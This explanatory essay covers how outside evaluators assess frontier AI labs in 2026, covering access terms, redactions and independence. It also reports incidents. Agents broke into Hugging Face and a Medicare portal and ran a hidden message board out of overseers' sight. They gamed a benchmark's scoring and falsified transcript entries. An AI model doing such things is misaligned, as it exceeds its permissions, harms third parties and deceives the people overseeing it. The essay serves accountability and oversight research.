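The choice of baseline is especially important. METR compares the present with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If progress was unusually slow in METR's period, the right baseline would be a faster, earlier period, and Anthropic would be further from the threshold. But if AI was already helping noticeably by the middle of 2025, METR's baseline is too high and Anthropic may have passed the threshold some time ago.

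Anthropic's August comparison also differs from the one in its policy. In August, it compared the speed of its research with what it would be without AI. The policy compares the pace of overall progress with an earlier rate, and requires only that AI be a plausible cause. If the pace doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the speed-up, that could meet the policy's test but fall short on the August one.

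As Cotra summarises the policy, the threshold depends on what Anthropic "expects", so the company doesn't have to wait until it has observed a doubling. McCandlish says METR thought the pace could by default accelerate further. If Anthropic agrees, it is hard to see why a current figure of 1.9 should keep the company below the threshold, unless it counts only what it expects in the very near future or thinks the index exaggerates progress.

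The facts are also still uncertain. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to read it. NDTV reports some disagreement within METR's team. These people had the same access and often the same data, so more access would not obviously have led them to agree. Better measurements might, particularly measurements of work that benchmarks don't capture.

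Nobody can show with present measurements whether Anthropic's pace is above or below two, so the answer depends on which of these the company has to show. If Anthropic were as cautious as it was with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it would treat the research threshold as crossed, but if it waited for clear proof of a doubling, it could use the same evidence to say that the threshold had not been met.

Under the company's policy, McCandlish and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, make that choice. On the day METR published, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would release its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood relative to the policy, along with new safety and security measures. The company could make its answer much easier to check, without revealing how it trains its models, by naming the earlier period it uses as a baseline and the measure it accepts for overall capabilities.

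## Whether an evaluator can be relied on when the company sets the terms

METR estimated Anthropic's pace after Anthropic invited it in as an evaluator, and Anthropic decided how much of the evidence the public could read. Such arrangements became more common in autumn 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators much the same access as company staff. The companies still choose the evaluators and negotiate the terms with them, so how far readers can trust the reports depends heavily on those terms.

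### What the chief executives promised

Dario Amodei made his pledge on 12 September 2026, in an essay that called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explained that, under the pledge, embedded evaluators would work inside the company "with access comparable to an employee's". They could watch models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and talk directly to staff. Anthropic expected them to check whether it was keeping its safety commitments, look for its blind spots and report incidents.

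On the same day that Amodei made his promise, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

Neither phrase makes clear what an evaluator can see, because employees of the same company have very different access. An engineer on a safety team may read test transcripts that a colleague in sales cannot open. The phrases also leave open what evaluators may publish. Anthropic admitted that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Both companies sought significant control over publication in their talks with evaluators because they feared exposing trade secrets, according to Reuters reporting in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level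 access in AI safety push*.

### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a research lab specialising in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's offer of "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", which include source code, checkpoints and monitoring systems. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord but, as thezvi points out, did not mention Altman's pledge.

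Each evaluator has its own terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one agreement in detail, and Apollo Research has also published many of its conditions. Press coverage gives fewer details about the terms for METR and Goodfire, and a dash marks any term it doesn't mention.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | — | Six weeks from early December | — |
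| Subject | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
| Material | Selected models, some unreleased; checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, at least one purely internal, with unedited reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
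| Contact with staff | Approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with anyone else | — | Approved researchers | — |
| What OpenAI may redact | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
| Attestation | Needed to publish what staff said, unless Apollo can establish it independently | — | — | — |
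| Publication | Two reports | Findings, after redaction | One report, with nothing on purely internal models | Some findings; the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

None of the four agreements covers judging whether a model has reached a capability threshold. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Even if all four evaluators did their work perfectly, they could still be unable to tell the public whether OpenAI was right to place Astra at the Critical level in cybersecurity.

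Apollo's work comes closest to that question. Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting safeguards, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. If one of these claims proved false, OpenAI would have more reason to worry that a model might also underperform on purpose when tested for dangerous abilities.

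The attestation rule limits what Apollo can publish from what people tell it. An attestation is a formal statement in which the company confirms a fact so that an evaluator can publish it. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the logs itself or if OpenAI attests to it. Otherwise, Apollo can only report that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule has a fair purpose, since employees can be mistaken or repeat rumours, and reporting a refusal at least warns readers that something is missing. But employees' memories are the main evidence for some facts, and the public learns those facts only if OpenAI consents.

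Transluce's agreement has a more serious restriction. Its staff will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish any results about it. This matters because developers make some of their most important determinations about such models. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, where Transluce can also raise disagreements about access or redactions. So people with some authority over the company will know about any problem Transluce finds in an internal model, even if the public doesn't.

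### The critics' complaints and OpenAI's reply

Transluce says that its access "is not comparable to" that of an employee. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to staff. She also complained that "Nobody has access to internal Slack", the messaging system OpenAI's employees use. An evaluator who reads only finished documents sees the company's conclusion, but messages might show who doubted it or which test the staff reran after a worrying result.

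OpenAI's control over the people involved also drew criticism. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the evaluators' teams and chooses which OpenAI staff they can speak to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but Transluce confirms that OpenAI may screen its team for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible, but the company under assessment decides who passes them.

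In October, METR had proposed a broad survey of how a developer's models misbehave, ideally with about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions would have. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope it agreed with METR was "less expansive". METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, but it could miss problems in a run that OpenAI left out of the agreement. OpenAI and METR have a preliminary agreement on a second, broader assessment of the company's monitoring, but have not yet settled its scope.

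Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for outside evaluators, so he knew how such work went in practice, though his dismissal may have made him judge the company more harshly. thezvi was glad that OpenAI had started and had picked credible partners. His main complaint was that none of the four would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, a job Anthropic had named for embedded evaluators in September.

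OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to staff outside the approved group and request statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Standards are indeed lacking, and a short pilot is a reasonable way to find out what works. OpenAI also intends to give Transluce broader access for about eight weeks in early 2027, including information on how test results affect decisions to release models. But the reply doesn't explain why the agreements provide less than the promised "employee-like access". Altman chose that phrase himself, and by the time OpenAI signed, Anthropic had already given one evaluator access much closer to it.

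### Anthropic's tiers of access

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

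Anthropic withholds the architecture because METR's evaluators may also work with other companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason. These details can matter a great deal, and METR relied on some of them in its assessment of four companies earlier in 2026.

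The publication rights are the biggest advance. METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. The company can't veto them and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

To protect secrets, the six also work apart from the rest of METR. Even colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what they are doing. This makes a leak less likely, but the team also can't show a puzzling result to most of the people best able to help.

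Anthropic compares the arrangement with banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who objects that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and notes that banks get larger teams whose members rotate. A bank also can't choose its examiners or negotiate their terms. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect.

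Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluators, and METR is the only one in the top tier. Middle-tier evaluators receive less information but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public. Lowest-tier evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. The outside evaluator whose review bears most directly on Anthropic's threshold for those weapons therefore has the weakest publication rights. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom once the review is finished.

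### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Accenture, a consulting company with about 799,000 employees, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes attacking models to expose their flaws, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. The deal isn't exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that Accenture will do similar work for other developers.

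Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says the money is for building capacity in independent evaluation, while Accenture describes it as an investment in AI safety, which could include much besides evaluation. The sum is therefore weak evidence of how many evaluators will work inside Anthropic or what they will be able to see. In October, a month after the announcement, Anthropic said its partnerships with evaluators other than METR were still at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

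Accenture also makes money from Anthropic's models. The two companies announced a joint business group in December 2025. According to TechInformed, the group would train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, and tens of thousands of the firm's developers would use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic said the companies would jointly invest in a centre inside Accenture to design AI products for clients. If Accenture's evaluators found that Claude's safeguards didn't work, the finding could alarm the clients to whom its consultants recommend Claude.

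On the day of the September announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make an embedded evaluator "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists their minimum conditions:

- AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them.
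- It should accept no payment that depends on its findings.

Accenture appears to fail the second condition. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* suggests this by contrasting the joint business group with the letter.

Accenture's size partly offsets its conflict of interest. Even if Anthropic paid its entire $1 billion to Accenture in equal amounts over five years, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture could afford to lose the contract, whereas a small evaluator with one large client might not survive. Accenture can also hire and train people on a scale that no nonprofit in the field can match. But the people who manage the relationship with Anthropic will care about keeping it much more than 0.3% suggests. A strict separation between Faculty and the joint business group would reduce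 the conflict, although readers would have to trust Accenture to enforce it.

An evaluator's independence can be disputed even when it has no commercial business with the companies. The Straits Times reports that critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, doubt METR's independence, pointing to its links with people who work for or invest in Anthropic. METR responds that neither the companies nor their executives fund it, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* adds that METR accepts no compensation for its assessments.

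### When readers can't see the evidence

An evaluator with its own funding may still have to withhold much of its evidence from the public. In an assessment of Anthropic's research pace, separate from the embedded programme, METR gave the company a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in it, so METR warned that "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal", ETV Bharat reports. The redactions also limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates.

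Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could also provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR was concerned about. He thought Anthropic had made the right call, but described it as a trade-off the company was still assessing.

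That is a good reason to hide a training method but a weaker reason to hide how fast a company is improving, because a rival can't copy a growth rate. The two are sometimes hard to separate, since a chart of progress might reveal when a new method came into use. But Anthropic could probably have let METR publish more precise estimates while keeping the causes secret. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it had commercial reasons to watch what it disclosed about its research.

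METR publishes a redaction summary statement, a short note on what the company removed and whether it matters. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the statement says that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". When something important is missing, METR can issue a "qualified" statement, much as an accountant qualifies an opinion on a company's books.

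An evaluator's report may leave out details that support a statement without saying that they were redacted. In its report on four companies, METR described its choice of which redactions to mention as a subjective judgement, and a number of interesting details that supported its main claims were redacted without any note. Readers could infer that METR didn't think the missing material would have changed its conclusions, but not that nothing interesting was missing or that they would have agreed with METR if they had seen the material.

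METR sometimes doesn't assess a company's decision to withhold evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on evidence from inside the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

The terms improved during 2026. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that its post on GPT-5.6 Sol had needed review and approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team. When two outside researchers tested OpenAI's monitoring in July and August, OpenAI accompanied them on site, and their devices never left the premises. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. In September,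 Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its tests on Claude Opus 5.5, although METR approved the final text. A few weeks later, METR had the right to challenge Anthropic's redactions in public, and in November Apollo and Transluce won the right to say how OpenAI's redactions affected their conclusions.

### How much a clean report is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how the terms affect what a reader should believe. Suppose that, of 200 AI models, 100 have crossed a capability threshold and 100 haven't. An evaluator examines each one and either raises an alarm or publishes a clean report. Its false alarm rate is 10%, so it wrongly raises an alarm about 10 of the 100 models that haven't crossed the threshold and publishes clean reports on the other 90.

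With broad access, the evaluator catches 80% of the crossings. It misses 20 of the 100 models that have crossed, and they get clean reports too. A reader who sees a clean report can work out the chance that the model has crossed anyway:

missed crossings ÷ all clean reports = 20 ÷ (20 + 90) = 18%

Now suppose narrow access lets the same evaluator catch only 40% of crossings. It misses 60:

60 ÷ (60 + 90) = 40%

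The reader started with a 50% probability that the system had crossed the threshold. The finding from the evaluator with broad access lowered that to 18%, while the finding from the one with narrow access barely changed it, even though both evaluators may have written that they found no sign of a crossing.

Narrow access makes alarms less reliable, but the effect is much smaller than for all-clear results. With broad access, the evaluator raises 80 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so an alarm means an 89% chance that the model has crossed the threshold. With narrow access, it raises 40 correct alarms and 10 false ones, and the chance is still 80%. A company that restricts access therefore mostly weakens the reassurance it can get from the evaluation. This gives it a self-interested reason to grant broad access, but only if readers pay attention to the terms of the evaluation.

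Redaction can leave readers almost as badly off as narrow access would, even when the evaluator knows much more. Suppose that in half of the cases where the evaluator with broad access raises an alarm, redactions make the public report look clean. Of the 100 models that have crossed, 60 now look clean, made up of the 20 the evaluator missed and 40 whose alarms were redacted. Of the 100 that haven't crossed, 95 look clean. The chance that a model with a clean-looking report has crossed is therefore 60 out of 155, or 39%.

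Nobody knows the catch rates for these agreements, and they will differ from one threshold to another. Researchers could estimate them by planting a known ability or hidden objective in a model and counting how often evaluators find it with different kinds of access. Until they do, readers have to guess the rates from the agreements' terms, which is possible only if those terms are public.

### Which remedies would help

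An evaluator with independent funding doesn't have to fear losing a client. METR relies on donors, Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, and Anthropic says that in the long term funding "should come from pooled or government sources". But evaluators also depend on companies for access. OpenAI decides whether Transluce can see more than first agreed, and it supplies the computing power, devices and workspace. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report might keep all its donors but never be given access again. A pooled fund would do more good if it also assigned evaluators to companies, so that a company couldn't pick a lenient one or decline to invite back a strict one.

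Rotation is meant to stop evaluators from growing too close to the people they assess. It suits banking because new examiners can apply methods the profession has used for decades. An AI evaluator needs months to learn which logs exist and what they record, so replacing a team of six at once would lose much of the team's value. Replacing one or two members at a time would lose less. But if the company can approve or reject each new member, every change of staff gives it another chance to influence the team.

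Several evaluators can catch what one misses, as long as they examine the same question in different ways. In the example with narrow access, two evaluators whose mistakes are unrelated would both miss 36 of the 100 crossings and both give clean reports to 81 of the 100 other models. Two clean reports would leave a 31% chance of a crossing, compared with 40% after one. It would take four such evaluators to do slightly better than one with broad access, and four clean reports would leave a chance of about 16%. They would also raise more false alarms, since at least one of the four would wrongly object to 34 of the 100 models that hadn't crossed.

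OpenAI has four evaluators, but they are mostly studying different things, so their clean reports wouldn't confirm one another. If a company gave several evaluators the same incomplete set of transcripts, they would probably miss the same things, and later reports would add little to the first. Anthropic expects developers to work with several evaluators at once. That would be most useful if at least two of them looked at each important threshold and could ask for different evidence.

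Letting an evaluator describe the limits on its work is a small concession for a company, and it helps a lot with redaction. If the evaluator in the example could mark every report in which redactions had hidden an alarm, readers could set those reports aside, and the chance of a crossing given one of the remaining clean reports would again be only 18%. Transluce plans to go further by listing what access it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions. Such a list helps readers judge how much the evaluator might have missed, but it can't show what was in the material the evaluator never saw. Evaluators also have to mark reports selectively, because readers will learn to skip a warning that appears on every report.

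Confidential reports to a government would most directly address McCandlish's defence. The FRONTIER Act would require licensed verifiers to make such reports. The nearest equivalent in OpenAI's agreement with Transluce is the copy for the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to OpenAI's own foundation. A government official who could read METR's full 100 pages on Anthropic could tell the public whether the hidden evidence supported METR's conclusions, without giving other developers a roadmap. The official would need the expertise to judge that evidence, and would still see only what METR had collected. If an evaluator missed threshold crossings because its access was too narrow, its confidential report would miss them too.

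## What becomes known when the company does not choose to publish it

Evaluators who work inside a company see what the company has agreed to show them. Outsiders learned some of the most important facts of 2026 without a company's consent. The victim of an attack published its findings, an Australian minister released government emails, dismissed employees posted their side of a dispute, and a state attorney general filed a lawsuit. But most of them spoke only after an AI agent had got into somebody else's systems.

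### How long each incident took to come out

Hugging Face is a site where developers share AI models and datasets. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance system.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | Notice to those affected or to a government | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents set up an unauthorised message board | From 12 May | A team noticed around 26 May | — | 5 August |
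| An OpenAI agent entered a Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations | From April | By 30 July | — | 30 July |

Most of the OpenAI dates come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The Anthropic dates come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A dash means these accounts give no date for a notice.

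Hugging Face discovered the attack on its systems by itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish, but the company didn't know whose system it was. OpenAI didn't know either, and contacted Hugging Face the next day as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems led its staff to investigate, and a day later they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face's investigators had meanwhile found the name of an OpenAI server, so they might have traced the attack to OpenAI anyway, though probably later.

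OpenAI had missed earlier chances to notice. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity test but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July their colleagues found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal server. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and the events that led to the breach began the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not yet know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered. If a regulator had asked them that week whether their agents were under control, they could have sincerely given the wrong answer.

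The Medicare case took much longer to come out. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending, and the agent got into the Medicare web portal after the site blocked its access to some information. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public 98 days later. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident about 55 days after it happened, after finding it in a review of past training and test runs. OpenAI first told someone in Australia 29 days after that, by writing to an inbox for tip-offs from the public.

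The Australian government accounted for the last 14 days. Its staff first saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September. One official planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without the government's consent, so a government that receives a warning may also want to keep it quiet for a while. The public knows these details because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the documents, and the minister tabled almost 100 pages in parliament on 23 November.

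Nine days after OpenAI admitted to attacking Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed its three breaches, which had happened during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that OpenAI's scandal made Anthropic look harder for breaches of its own. Anthropic's head of safeguards later told an Australian inquiry that the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" after the Hugging Face attack and had found nothing like the Medicare breach, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

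### What the incidents implied for a cyber threshold

The Hugging Face breach is the strongest evidence of the four about OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model can meet that threshold by carrying out new attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. The agents' goal was to pass a test, and no human told them to attack anyone. They found previously unknown flaws and gained administrator-level control of part of Hugging Face's systems. On the day it admitted responsibility, OpenAI (2026) wrote that abilities seen in earlier tests "do apply in real-world settings". A month later, OpenAI concluded in its technical report that agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments", which closely matches the threshold's wording.

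OpenAI nevertheless didn't announce that the internal research model behind most of the attack had reached Critical. The first model it placed at that level was Astra, six weeks after the disclosure. One argument that the research model fell short of Critical is that about 700 agents took part, while the threshold describes what one model can do. Another is that the agents relied partly on login details that people had left exposed online. I don't find the first argument very convincing, because an attacker with the model could also run hundreds of copies. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model by 25 July, which was at least as strong a precaution as the threshold would have called for, but it did so only after the harm had occurred.

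The breach also cast doubt on the test the agents were taking. ExploitGym is meant to measure whether a model can find and exploit software flaws by itself. The agents quickly worked out how to produce the required answers without doing the tasks, and they wrongly believed the scoring system would check how they had got them. Unless staff read the transcripts, some of those answers could have counted as successes and given the company a misleading score to use in its determination.

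A separate event concerned Astra more directly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 19 July a different internal model from the same family as Astra obtained administrator credentials inside OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI points out that the two models had different later-stage training. Even so, the company had this evidence 19 days before it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it did not publish the details until 26 August.

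The other breaches are much weaker evidence of the models' skill. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the Medicare breach "not super sophisticated", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's promises to state attorneys general, notes that Anthropic and Meta had accidentally left their models in environments that weren't sealed off, so those models didn't have to break out. These cases are more useful for judging what models will do when nobody is watching and how long a company takes to notice.

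### What METR and Redwood could and could not establish

Once the Hugging Face attack was public, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate. On 29 July they agreed on seven questions, such as what the agents had done, why, and whether they had tried to hide it. Two METR staff and Redwood's chief scientist planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. They stayed for six, because OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more data.

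The extra days gave the investigators much more evidence. On their first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, some of which they already had. By the end they had around 1,300 transcripts, with the agents' unedited reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the board, most of them fragments of files. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. METR says that both return visits led the team to expand and revise its report significantly.

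The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They also corrected OpenAI's first explanation, given in July, that its models had attacked Hugging Face to get the solutions to the test. According to the investigators, the agents could already produce the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it.

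The agents shared tools and divided up the work, which helped them reach milestones that the investigators think none of them could have reached alone. Often they succeeded because some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk. A developer that tests for a capability threshold with one agent at a time could therefore underestimate what the same model can do in a large group.

The agreement with OpenAI excluded several important questions:

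- how the behaviour arose during training
- whether it was part of a wider pattern of incidents
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how far the damage to its security went

Some of what remained was also hard to establish. The investigators couldn't question the research model, which OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer use either. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. The examples the team found were all small and obvious experiments, but it couldn't rule out subtler falsifications. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. The team noticed no deliberate deception, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed any.

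OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and it removed some context about how the research model was trained and used. A reader commenting on a forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected to the company taking credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms. The reader wanted the law to require companies, after sufficiently serious incidents, to give investigators the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates air crashes in the United States. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR's proposal for investigating such incidents includes tracing the misbehaviour back to particular training runs, and that METR acknowledges a full investigation could take weeks or months.

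### Employees who speak to outsiders

A company's staff can notice a problem long before any investigator arrives, as the OpenAI team that saw the message board in May did. But they may have signed agreements that stop them talking about it. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protected them too little, because those laws focus on illegal conduct and many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. They asked companies to let staff anonymously contact the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

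Legislators have since adopted part of this. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people within the company if they reasonably believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or has broken the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The EU's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

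SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so an employee who thinks the company ignored its own threshold may have a breach of the law to report, if the threshold is precise enough to show one. But the law protects reports only to listed recipients, and the list leaves out journalists and outside evaluators.

That omission looks important given that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Korbak, who had dealt with METR during its investigation, wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed he was actually dismissed because he had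 warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three fired researchers said in a joint letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026) reports that they also denied being the source of a news article about security concerns over OpenAI's latest model.

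OpenAI gave a different account. It said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and had uncovered a breach of trust that went beyond what their letter described. Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the statement, in which OpenAI also said it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and promised to keep working with independent safety organisations.

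Outsiders can't tell which account is right, since OpenAI hasn't said what information the researchers mishandled. Both could be partly true. An employee who wants an evaluator to understand a problem may share more than company policy allows, and a company may enforce that policy more strictly against someone who has been making trouble. Either way, without a specific explanation, the researchers' former colleagues don't know exactly what they may say to an evaluator, which could discourage them from talking to one.

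### What officials can obtain afterwards

Officials can demand documents and testimony that no employee could safely provide. Three inquiries with different powers opened or became public after the Hugging Face attack.

An official confirmed on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The commission can demand documents and testimony, but it must keep most of what it collects confidential while it investigates, so the public may learn nothing until the commission files a complaint or reaches a settlement.

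Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI's breach in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). A Senate committee can subpoena records, question executives publicly under oath and publish what it collects, but it can't fine a company or order it to change its practices. Republicans lose control of the Senate in January 2027 and will then need Democrats' help to issue subpoenas.

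California has gone furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October and sued it in San Francisco on 16 November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing". NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

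Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). But IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that nobody has confirmed that all 80 were cyberattacks. "Lost control" could cover anything from a serious intrusion to an agent opening a website it wasn't supposed to visit. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. No court has ruled on any of these claims.

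OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In the statements NPR and the Associated Press quoted, its spokesperson neither confirmed nor disputed the number 80.

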